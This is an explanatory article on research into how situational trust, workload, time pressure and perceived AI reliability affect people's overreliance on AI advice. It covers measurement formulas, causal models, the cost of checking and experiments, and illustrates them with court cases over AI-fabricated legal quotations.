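# Situational Trust, Workload and Overreliance on AI Advice

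## What situational trust, workload and overreliance mean and how they are measured

Overreliance on AI means following an AI's advice when the advice is wrong. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), psychology and computer science suspect that it is more likely when the AI seems reliable, useful or objective, or expresses no doubt. They also suspect that a heavy workload, a shortage of time or a complex task makes it more likely. One explanation is that these conditions temporarily raise the user's trust, which leads the user to follow the advice. Another is that busy users follow the advice because checking it takes too much effort, regardless of how much they trust the AI.

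A 2025 court case shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. That June, a lawyer had a brief due in a federal court in New York, in an emergency case he had brought to stop his client's deportation to India. By his own account, he had not practised in federal court for decades and had just lost three days of work to a respiratory infection. He considered asking for an extension but suspected the court would dislike the request. So he used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, for research and drafting, and filed the brief without checking it. The brief attributed quotations to Supreme Court decisions that do not contain them. Judge Nardacci (2025), in *Kaur v. Desso*, fined him $1,000.

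The lawyer also admitted that he had known at the time that AI tools fabricate quotations. He relied on the tool, since he filed the text, and this was overreliance because the quotations were false. Whether he trusted the tool is much harder to establish. He knew that such tools invent quotations, so he did not trust it blindly, but he may still have expected this particular brief to be sound. Or he may have had little confidence in it and run out of time.

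He also gave his explanation in response to an order to show why the court should not punish him. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, concerns a government lawyer with a similar story. While working on several filings, he saved one over the draft of another, panicked, and used AI to catch up without verifying the quotations. The court rejected his claim that the lapse was unintentional, partly because he had not mentioned AI in his first two explanations. People's accounts of why they followed an AI deserve some caution, especially when they have something to lose.

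### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Most of this literature starts from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve his or her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Lee and See place this attitude in a chain borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. That behaviour is reliance, which for a person using an AI advisor means acting on its advice.

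Factors other than trust can also affect reliance. Lee and See name workload and self-confidence (the person's belief that he or she can do the task well alone). In their example, an operator trusts an automatic system but doesn't use it because there is no time to switch it on. With AI advice, lack of time often increases reliance instead, because the advice is already on the screen and only checking it takes time.

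*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, describes trust as involving a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. The difference matters when studying whether trust causes reliance. If trust already means being willing to rely, it is unsurprising that trusting people rely more.

Trust and reliance can also occur separately. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, imagine a judge who, because of a bad past experience, distrusts COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge may still base a sentence on the program's output, for lack of an alternative or to shift responsibility.

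Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Older papers on automation call roughly the same failures "misuse" and "disuse". Overtrust, by contrast, is the attitude of trusting a system more than its abilities justify. A person can overtrust an AI for months without overrelying on it if the AI makes no mistakes in that time.

Some definitions of overreliance mix it with trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, say that overreliance is a behaviour and not a feeling, but they also describe it as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) equates it with trusting a system completely without checking the outcomes. Taken literally, these definitions make it true by definition that overreliance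 comes from trust, so a lawyer who files false quotations from a tool he distrusts would not be overrelying on it. It is better to define overreliance by the behaviour alone and use evidence to determine its cause.

Advice conformity means switching to the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, whether or not the AI is right. Conforming is overreliance if the advice is wrong, but the person benefits if it is right.

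### The layers of trust

Trust varies between people, systems and moments. *Trust in automated vehicles* traces the usual division into dispositional, situational and learned trust to Marsh and Dibben and then to Hoff and Bashir. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general, before encountering any particular system. It varies with age, culture and personality. Learned trust comes from experience or knowledge of one system. Situational trust depends on the present task, the setting and the user's state. For example, a lawyer might be wary of software by temperament, trust one drafting tool because it has given him twenty good results, and feel more inclined to rely on it tonight because he is ill and unsure of federal procedure.

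Workload, time pressure and task complexity belong to the situation. The other four conditions describe the system as the user perceives it, and authors classify them differently. Many place reliability and usefulness under learned trust, because people learn about them by using a system or hearing about it. *Trust in automated vehicles* counts the system's behaviour at a given moment as part of situational trust. Lee and See treat reliability as information about "performance", which is one basis of trust, and therefore as a cause of trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* reports Madsen and Gregor's scheme, in which perceived reliability is one of five components of trust itself, along with technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment.

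An AI's stated doubt can describe either the system or the situation. A notice that the AI is right 90% of the time describes the system and stays the same from case to case, while a remark that it is unsure about this patient or this contract applies only to that case. Objectivity fits best under what Lee and See call "purpose", which includes whether an advisor has a motive to lie.

### Measuring trust

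The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives the standard single item, "I trust the agent", which people rate on a scale of agreement. Longer questionnaires are meant to capture more. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the one that AI researchers use most in 2000, and designed it to yield a single score. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated what they saw. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, better than a single scale. So a person can apparently feel both trust and distrust, as the lawyer in *Kaur* may well have done, and a single score would hide this.

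Studies of situational trust need frequent answers, so the length of a questionnaire matters. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale valid and reliable for AI but too long for many settings where people must answer often, and also tested a short form. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* notes that a questionnaire after the task can miss quick changes during it, and that memory and the outcome of the task can affect the answers. Repeated or continuous ratings avoid these problems, but having to rate an AI every minute presumably adds to the user's workload and prompts them to think more about whether the AI is right.

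Situational trust has its own questionnaire, the six-item Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving. *Under pressure* used it with 37 people who sat in a simulated automated car during a ransomware attack and a screen failure. The researchers tried to measure each layer of trust separately, so they added two items of their own for learned trust and a 19-item questionnaire for dispositional trust. The last is an odd choice because it includes questions on reliability and competence, on understanding and on familiarity, which are hard to answer without a particular system in mind.

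The situational scale has a related weakness, which is that some of its items may measure perceived performance instead of trust. *VR Human-Centric Winter Lane Detection*, which adapted the scale for snowy roads, lists its six elements as trust, reaction, activities other than driving, performance, risk and judgment. With the item on other activities removed, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items of a scale vary together, was 0.81. That is good consistency, but it doesn't rule out the problem. If an experimenter tells half the participants that an AI is highly accurate, their trust scores may rise partly because some items measure how well they think the AI performs.

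Many researchers treat following the AI as the sign of trust instead of asking people about it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* argues that the same decision to rely can come from high trust in one person and low trust in another. The practice is a more serious problem when studying whether trust causes reliance, because it measures reliance, the supposed effect, and calls it trust.

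### Workload, task complexity and time pressure

Workload is the mental resources that all of a person's current tasks demand, relative to the resources the person has. It can rise even when the tasks stay the same, as when a respiratory infection reduces a person's capacity to write a brief. Task complexity, one of several sources of workload, is how many elements the task the AI advises on has and how hard they are to combine. Time pressure is a limit that leaves a person less time than they would otherwise take.

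Workload, task complexity and time pressure often occur together, as they did in *Kaur*, but they can also occur separately. A clerk with forty simple forms and a ringing telephone has a high workload even though no single task is complex, and a tax question with a month to answer it is complex but not urgent. An experiment that makes the task harder while keeping the deadline fixed has probably changed all three, so its results cannot show which one mattered.

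The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. Pearson (2016) gave it to students after an experimental task, alongside a ten-item scale of dispositional trust. Temporal demand is felt time pressure, so the total score mixes time pressure with other parts of workload, which a careful study would separate. More helpfully, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, list ratings of mental demand separately from ratings of complexity.

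Asking people about their workload after a task also leaves it unclear whether workload affected reliance or reliance affected workload. Someone who accepts every suggestion has less to do and may report a low workload for that reason. A researcher who then compared workload with reliance could mistakenly conclude that a high workload makes people follow advice less.

Counting items avoids the problem because the experimenter sets the number of images to sort or alarms to watch and so knows the load in advance, although people will differ in how heavy it feels. Researchers can also add a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and take slow responses as a sign that the main task has used up the person's capacity. These response times are harder to interpret in research on trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that people also respond faster on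 a second task when they trust the system that helps with the first, so a quick response may mean that the main task is light or that the user has stopped watching the AI.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

Most experiments borrow a set-up from research on human advice, the judge-advisor system. The participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

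weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, the AI advises 140, and the person settles on 130. The weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, because the person moved three quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the person kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice outright. The fraction is upside down in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis, which would give 1.33 here and a larger number the less a person moved. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to drop those cases, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, did.

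The weight of advice measures conformity to advice, and its formula does not include the correct answer. In the example, moving from 100 to 130 reduces the person's error from 40 to 10 if the correct answer is 140, but increases it from 10 to 20 if the correct answer is 110.

For answers that are simply yes or no, the corresponding measure is the switch rate:

switch rate = cases where the user changed to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's

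To find overreliance, the researcher must also know which advice was right:

overreliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

If an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user follows 70 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, the user agrees with the AI in 78% of cases. Overreliance is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%, and underreliance is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so the user is correct in 70 + 12 cases. Despite 40% overreliance, the user's accuracy is therefore 82%, slightly better than the AI's 80%.

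Now compare two other users of the same AI.

| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as above | 70 | 8 | 78% | 40% | 12.5% | 82% |
| B | 78 | 0 | 78% | 0% | 2.5% | 98% |
| C | 58 | 20 | 78% | 100% | 27.5% | 58% |

B catches every error and C catches none, yet all three agree with the AI equally often. Agreement counts all the advice a user followed, right or wrong, so two users can have the same agreement rate even if one followed much more wrong advice. A study that reports only agreement, or only a rise in agreement when people are busy, has not shown overreliance.

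The 40% may overstate how often the AI misled User A, because A might have made some of those 8 mistakes alone. Comparing A's first answers with the final ones helps separate these cases. Suppose that in the 20 cases with wrong advice, A's first answer was right in 15 and wrong in 5. Suppose also that A kept the 5 wrong answers and switched to the AI's error in 3 of the other cases. The AI then misled A in 3 of the 15 cases where it could have, or 20%. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies count all wrong advice that people end up agreeing with, while ten count only cases where the first answer and the advice differed.

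Their own formula for overreliance keeps 3 as the numerator but divides by every case of initial disagreement, including those where the AI was right. If A also disagreed at first with 25 pieces of correct advice, the denominator is 40 and the rate falls to 7.5%. The same behavior can therefore score 40%, 20% or 7.5%, so rates from different papers can't be compared without checking their denominators.

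Requiring a first answer, however, makes participants do the task themselves before they see any advice, which is the work a hurried person would like to skip. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used this kind of procedure. It isolates the influence of advice well, but it is a poor way to observe people who follow advice to save effort, such as the lawyer in *Kaur*, who never wrote a first version of his quotations.

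His case shows another difficulty, which Ibrahim and colleagues discuss. Language models usually produce text over several exchanges rather than a single answer that is right or wrong, and a user may keep one part and discard another. The lawyer's brief cited real Supreme Court decisions but attributed false quotations to them, so much of the advice was right if we count the decisions cited, but not if we count the quotations. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text the user keeps in the final version, sentence by sentence if necessary.

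They also recommend recording monitoring, which means checking the AI's output or the underlying data to verify the advice, for instance by clicking through to sources. Someone who examines every case and is still misled can have the same rate of overreliance as someone who never checks, so researchers need a record of monitoring to tell them apart.

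## Theories of how the situation leads people to follow AI advice

Records of monitoring can also help to explain why people follow wrong advice. Suppose a clerk accepts more of an AI's mistakes on busy days than on quiet ones. She may trust the AI more on busy days, or she may just lack the time to check its advice. Telling her that the AI makes mistakes might help if she trusts it too much, but probably won't if she already knows that and doesn't have time to check.

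### Three causal patterns

Lee and See note that many articles describe trust as mediating reliance. On this account, the situation raises the user's trust, which leads the user to follow more advice. For example, a clerk with an unfamiliar tax form might start to see the AI as the expert and accept what it proposes.

Workload could also increase reliance on AI advice directly, without increasing trust. A busy clerk checks less, so she accepts errors she would have caught on a quiet day, even if her opinion of the AI stays the same or gets worse.

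The remaining pattern is moderation, in which workload changes how strongly trust affects whether people follow AI advice. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, suggests that a very difficult task almost forces people to depend on automation regardless of trust, which would make trust matter less. On the other hand, Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the automation. A person too busy to examine the AI's reasoning is in much the same position, so trust might matter more.

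An invented example shows how trust can fall while following rises. The log-odds of following are the natural logarithm of the chance of following divided by the chance of not following, so log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance. Suppose that

log-odds of following = 0.5 × trust + 1 × workload

where 0 is an average level of trust. With trust and workload both at 0, the user follows 50% of the advice. Workload then rises to 1, and trust falls to −0.4 because the user has noticed some errors. The log-odds become −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, and following rises to about 69%. The loss of trust alone would have reduced it to 45%.

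Trust affects whether people follow the AI here, since at any given workload those who trust it more also follow it more. But trust does not explain why busy people follow the AI, although a researcher who found that correlation might conclude that it does.

Some experiments have produced part of this pattern. Patton cites one by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people with a higher workload spent less time looking at the automated task, although they also trusted the automation less. In another, by Zhang and Yang, people looked less as the load increased, but their trust stayed the same. A direct effect of workload through checking would make people look less, though looking less does not necessarily mean following the advice more.

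If workload moderates the effect of trust, it would change the weight on trust. At low workload, a user with trust of 1 follows 62% of the advice and a user with trust of −1 follows 38%. If high workload reduces the weight from 0.5 to 0.1, they follow 75% and 71%, so trust hardly affects how often they follow the advice. If high workload raises the weight to 1, they follow 88% and 50%.

The patterns therefore predict different results:

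| Pattern | Trust when workload rises | Following when workload rises and trust stays the same | Weight of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation through trust | Rises | Does not change | Does not change |
| Direct effect | May rise, fall or stay the same | Rises | Does not change |
| Moderation | May rise, fall or stay the same | Changes by an amount that depends on trust | Rises or falls |

More than one pattern can operate at once, and the results are easy to misread. With the weight on trust fixed at 0.5, the two users follow 82% and 62% of the advice at high workload. The gap between them narrows from 24 percentage points to 20 only because percentages bunch together as they approach 100, but this can be mistaken for moderation. Researchers need to check for moderation in log-odds as well as in percentages.

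A fall in checking is also compatible with both a direct effect of workload and one that works through trust, since people who trust an AI more may check it less. A better test is to make checking very easy for some of the busy participants. If they follow no more wrong advice than people with time to spare, the effort of checking was probably the obstacle. Researchers can also vary trust separately, such as by telling some participants about the AI's past errors, and see whether this has more effect at high or low workload.

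The order of events also matters, because following advice can raise trust. Patton recounts that Sheridan, an early researcher on trust in automation, suggested in 1989 that people come to trust the things they depend on because they want to. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes another way this could happen. In its simulation, people can solve a problem alone, use the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it first. Those who verify learn how good the answer was, whereas those who do not verify learn less and remember the result as better than it was. A user who stopped checking during a busy month could therefore end it with more trust than before, even if trust had nothing to do with why they stopped. A researcher who surveyed users at the end of the month would find high trust and high reliance together, and could easily conclude that the trust had caused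 the reliance.

### When trust and reliance come apart

According to Patton's summary of Hoff and Bashir, trust and reliance are less closely linked when people cannot judge how much the automation is helping, and when they have little freedom to decide whether to use it. For example, a clerk whose employer requires her to process every form with an AI will rely on it whether or not she trusts it. Hoff and Bashir also list factors that can change reliance without changing trust: the effort needed to engage the system, the alternatives to it, time constraints, and the person's awareness of the situation and physical well-being. Most of these applied to the lawyer in *Kaur*, who was ill, short of time and out of practice in federal court.

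Self-confidence can also affect whether people use automation, even when their trust in it stays the same. Pak et al. (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, credit Lee and Moray with the finding that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation. Researchers usually express this by subtracting self-confidence from trust and predicting that people use the automation when the result is positive. Suppose a clerk rates her trust in the AI at 6 out of 10 and her confidence with ordinary forms at 7, so she does them herself. A complicated form then lowers her confidence to 4, and she turns to the AI, although her trust in it is still 6. She would do the same even if her trust fell to 5. In Patton's experiments, people with a larger difference between trust and self-confidence used automation more.

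Doubting oneself on a hard task is often sensible, but the task may be hard for the AI too. If the complicated form makes the AI much less accurate and the clerk doesn't notice, she starts to follow the AI's advice just when it gets worse.

The theory fits AI advice less well than it fits the automatic controllers it was developed from. In the older experiments, people chose between running a process by hand and switching on a controller. A person given AI advice can also check it, and someone with low self-confidence and plenty of time may do so. Subtracting one rating from the other also assumes that a 6 for trust means the same as a 6 for self-confidence, which is far from obvious.

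Self-confidence complicates comparisons of the causal patterns. When a hard task makes people less confident in their own ability, they follow AI advice more without any change in their trust in the AI. This looks like a direct effect of workload, even if they have plenty of time to check the advice. Studies need to measure self-confidence separately to rule this out.

### Attention and automation bias

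Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads people to make omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they act on a wrong recommendation. Overreliance on explicit AI advice mostly consists of commission errors, but a doctor who overlooks a tumour because an AI marked the scan as clear has made an omission error.

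In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias largely in terms of attention. They link it to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task seems to run well without them, so people attend to the others. As long as the system works, ignoring it does no harm, which encourages people to check it even less, so their attention is on other tasks when it fails.

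Trust matters in this account because a person who expects the system to work has less reason to watch it. But workload can also draw attention away by itself, so the account allows for both an effect mediated by trust and a direct effect. A person may also look at the right data without taking in that it contradicts the advice, and so follow advice that is wrong. Records of clicks or eye movements would miss this failure, because they would show that the person had checked the data.

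Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. This finding is a problem for theories in which people choose how much to check. If lapses of attention are involuntary, a user can know that the AI makes errors, want to catch them and still miss them. But if people are deciding that a check isn't worth the effort, making the check easier or the error more serious should change how much they check.

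### The cost of checking

Whether a check is worth making depends on what it costs and how much loss it prevents. On average, it pays if

chance that the advice is wrong × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose an AI's advice is wrong 10% of the time, an undetected error takes 20 minutes to fix, and a 3-minute check catches 80% of errors. The check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 20 = 1.6 minutes, which is less than the 3 minutes it takes. If the advice is wrong 20% of the time, the check saves an average of 3.2 minutes, slightly more than it takes. The break-even error rate is 18.75%.

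Trust and workload affect different parts of this calculation. A user who trusts the AI more expects it to be wrong less often. If she trusts it too much and thinks the error rate is 10% when it is really 20%, she will skip checks that would have saved her time. Workload mostly affects the check itself. A tired or distracted user might catch only half of the errors, so even at a 20% error rate, a check would take 3 minutes and save only 2. She may also have something more urgent to do with those 3 minutes. In both cases, she stops checking even though her trust in the AI hasn't changed.

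The calculation also shows how the time a check takes could moderate the effect of trust. Consider two users, one who thinks the AI is wrong 10% of the time and one who thinks it is wrong 20% of the time. If a check takes 30 seconds, it is worth doing when the error rate is above about 3%, so both users check. If it takes 5 minutes, it is worth doing only when the error rate is above about 31%, so neither does. Their different levels of trust affect their behaviour only when the time required is in between. An experiment with very easy or very laborious checks could therefore find no effect of trust, while one with 3-minute checks could find a large effect.

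Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain by getting it right. People don't usually calculate this trade-off, but their behaviour may roughly follow it. The study tested this idea by asking people to find the true exit of a maze with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people followed more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made errors easier to spot, because a wrong path went through a wall, and this reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

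The researchers tried to prevent trust from affecting the results by giving the AI no human traits, calling its answers "suggestions" and not stating its accuracy. This keeps information about the AI the same across conditions, but people may still trust the AI more, or themselves less, in a large maze than in a small one. The effect of pay is more persuasive evidence that people follow the AI to avoid the effort of checking, since there is no obvious reason why a bonus for correct answers would make anyone trust the AI less. It also suggests that overreliance is not entirely an involuntary lapse of attention.

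The highlighted path helped because people could check it at a glance. Other explanations only make an answer look better supported. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it seem more authoritative. It describes an experiment in which explanations alone led people to follow a language model's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong, while source citations were associated with less overreliance.

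### When following unchecked is reasonable

When checking advice takes more time than it saves, a sensible person will sometimes follow wrong advice. If an AI gives 100 pieces of advice and 10 are wrong, a user who never checks follows all 10 errors and loses 200 minutes to them. A user who checks everything spends 300 minutes checking, still misses 2 errors, and loses another 40 minutes to them. The user who never checks saves 140 minutes, but by the usual measure her overreliance is 100%, compared with 20% for the user who checks everything. A high rate of overreliance therefore doesn't prove that users are lazy or have misplaced their trust.

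She could do better still by checking selectively. Suppose the AI marks 20 of the 100 answers as doubtful, and 8 of the 10 errors are among them. Checking only those 20 takes 60 minutes and catches 6.4 errors on average. The remaining 3.6 errors take up another 72 minutes, for a total of 132. Doubts about particular cases are therefore useful if they point to the errors.

Professional rules can leave room for this kind of judgement. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, discusses Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task, and the opinion allows less verification when earlier testing gives the lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The lawyer in *Kaur* had no such basis because he knew that AI tools invent quotations. Looking up a quotation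 takes a few minutes, while a false one could damage an emergency case and lead to a fine, so skipping the check is hard to justify on any plausible estimate of the risks.

His case also shows a limit of the calculation, because the person who checks may not be the one harmed by the error. If the AI is again wrong 20% of the time, but the clerk loses only 5 of the 20 minutes that each error wastes and a colleague loses the other 15, her 3-minute check saves her only 0.8 minutes on average. She has good reason to skip it, although checking would save the two of them slightly more time than it takes. Lawyers, doctors and civil servants are often in this position, because much of the harm from their errors falls on other people.

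The user also needs a way to learn the AI's error rate. She can test the AI in advance or check a sample of its answers, and these checks are useful for estimating the rate even if they catch too few errors to justify the time they take. An AI that was wrong 10% of the time in March may be wrong more often on a new kind of form in June, and a user who stopped checking in March would be slow to find out.

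### Evidence that the person and the AI share

People often have some evidence of their own and must decide how much weight to give the AI's advice. Even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is, they can misjudge this by treating its advice as independent when it is based on the same evidence as their own view, a mistake called correlation neglect. For example, a doctor who sees a shadow on an X-ray, and then hears that an AI has also flagged a possible tumour, may feel that two independent sources agree. If the AI was responding to the same shadow, the doctor has learned very little from its advice.

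Two models from 2026 examine the effects of correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers a person estimating a number, and finds that correlation neglect does not affect the expected error when there is no overlap but increases it when there is. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) consider yes-or-no questions and add a second quantity, trust, which is the weight a person gives the AI's evidence relative to the weight a rational person would give it. A value of 1 means no discount. Trust in this sense is closer to a measure of reliance than to an attitude, and they state that it does not represent a belief about how capable the AI is.

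In their November model, each side holds a number of clues, all equally informative. A person who ignores the overlap completely adds up the evidence like this:

total evidence = own evidence + weight × AI's evidence

Suppose the person has 10 clues and the AI has 5, of which 4 are among the person's 10. With a weight of 1, the person counts those 4 clues twice and gains only one new clue. If the person alone would be right 76.0% of the time, the AI's help lowers that to 75.8% in the model. The best weight in the model is one third, which reduces the double counting and gives an accuracy of 76.3%. A person who allowed for the overlap could do no better with the same two totals.

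AI advice can make such a person worse than working alone when the AI is weak enough and the overlap is greater than 1 − weight ÷ 2. At a weight of 1, that threshold is half of the AI's evidence. When the AI has as much evidence as the person, the best weight is 1 unless the overlap is total. When the AI has more, the best weight can be above 1. For example, it is 1.25 when the AI has 12 clues, the person has 10, and they share 6. So giving the AI less weight than it seems to deserve can protect people from a weak AI that repeats what they already know, but it is a mistake with a strong AI. The gains and losses in these examples are small, but they show that people taught an AI's exact accuracy would still not know how much weight to give its advice.

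As an AI improves, a person who ignores it will eventually do worse than the AI alone if there is any overlap. A fully rational person would never do worse than the AI.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or a much smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the AI, but they gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the rational weight. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. With Llama they reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama's own 78.7%.

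Workers who disagreed with GPT-4o ended up with its answer about 70% of the time, even though they gave its advice a weight of only 0.285. This is possible because an accurate AI supplies strong evidence. If an AI is right 95% of the time on a question, its answer has log-odds of 2.9, which a weight of 0.285 reduces to 0.84. A worker who is 60% sure of a different answer has log-odds of only 0.4 in favor of it, and so switches to the AI's answer. People can therefore give an AI too little weight on average and still often follow it when it is wrong.

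The estimate of a quarter may exaggerate how much workers discounted the AI. To measure how strong the AI's evidence was, the researchers asked each model the same question up to 50 times and counted how often it was right. Workers saw only one response, not the count. Some of the missing weight may therefore reflect this lack of information rather than reluctance to rely on the response they saw.

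Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The workers had read the AI's response, which the rule could not do, and apparently some could tell when the AI's reasoning was poor.

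ChatBench was a weak test of correlation neglect, since the estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but did not show how well they allowed for it. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The model has no term for workload. A busy person may well think less about where an AI's evidence comes from, and so count more of it twice, but testing this would require an experiment that varies workload and overlap separately.

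## Experiments on perceived reliability and stated uncertainty

The ChatBench workers had to judge from a single response how likely the AI was to be right, but people often have more information. They may have read that an AI is right 90% of the time, watched it make mistakes, or noticed that its answer begins with "I'm not sure". It makes sense to follow an AI more when it seems reliable and less when it expresses doubt. The important question for overreliance is whether doubt makes people reject wrong advice in particular, or right advice as well.

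### Stated and experienced accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three large experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event, then predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

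In the first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers built four real models with those accuracies that made identical predictions on the 40 cases in the experiment, so everyone saw the same advice regardless of what they had been told about its accuracy.

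People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its prediction more often than those told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switch rates and 5% of the variation in trust, which participants rated from 1 to 10. After 20 cases, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. In the remaining cases, stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching and 0.8% of the variation in trust.

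The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the switch rates. Participants gave both ratings at the end, so they rated their trust during the first half from memory. They had seen the model's score after that half, and it may have influenced the rating.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored 55% in the first half for some participants and 100% for others. Among those who saw the perfect score, people told that the model was 90% accurate still switched to its predictions more often than those told 60%. Stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference among those who saw 55%. In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw different scores in the first half but identical predictions in the second. The better the model had done, the more they trusted it and switched to its predictions, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy also had an effect, even after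 a score of 55%, perhaps because the gap between 50% and 90% was wider than the gap in the second experiment.

In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues also found signs that participants trusted the model more when it scored higher than they did, unless it had fallen far short of its advertised accuracy. Participants seem to have compared the model with themselves, which resembles the older finding that operators weigh their trust in automation against their self-confidence.

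These experiments show that reliability affects both trust and whether people follow advice, but not that it causes overreliance, because the measures combine right and wrong advice. They also don't show that people followed the advice because they trusted the model. A person who reads that a model is 95% accurate has good reason to follow its advice, and her higher trust rating may only restate what she read.

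A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer did not change how often people followed the model. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, higher pay reduced overreliance. One likely reason is that extra effort lets people find the AI's errors in a maze, but not in a prediction about whether a stranger wants a second date.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, later combined stated accuracy, experienced accuracy and the model's confidence in each prediction. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise the study as finding that confidence influenced whether people believed a prediction was correct, but that the accuracy they had observed more strongly affected whether they accepted it.

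### When the advice gets worse

An AI's accuracy can change while people are using it, and the timing of its errors may matter as well as their number. Yin and colleagues describe experiments in a simulated factory in which users' trust came to match the system's accuracy, although failures affected trust more than successes did. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found that consecutive errors damaged trust more than the same number of errors spread out.

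Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, examined a temporary decline in the accuracy of AI advice. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people classified either abstract shapes as one of two types or images as real or AI-generated. They did this alone in one session and, at least a day later, with advice from a simulated AI. The chance that the advice was right began at 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over three blocks of 24 cases, and returned to 90%. Before starting, some participants read that they should use the AI's advice but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The rest read that the AI performed well despite some errors and that they should use it.

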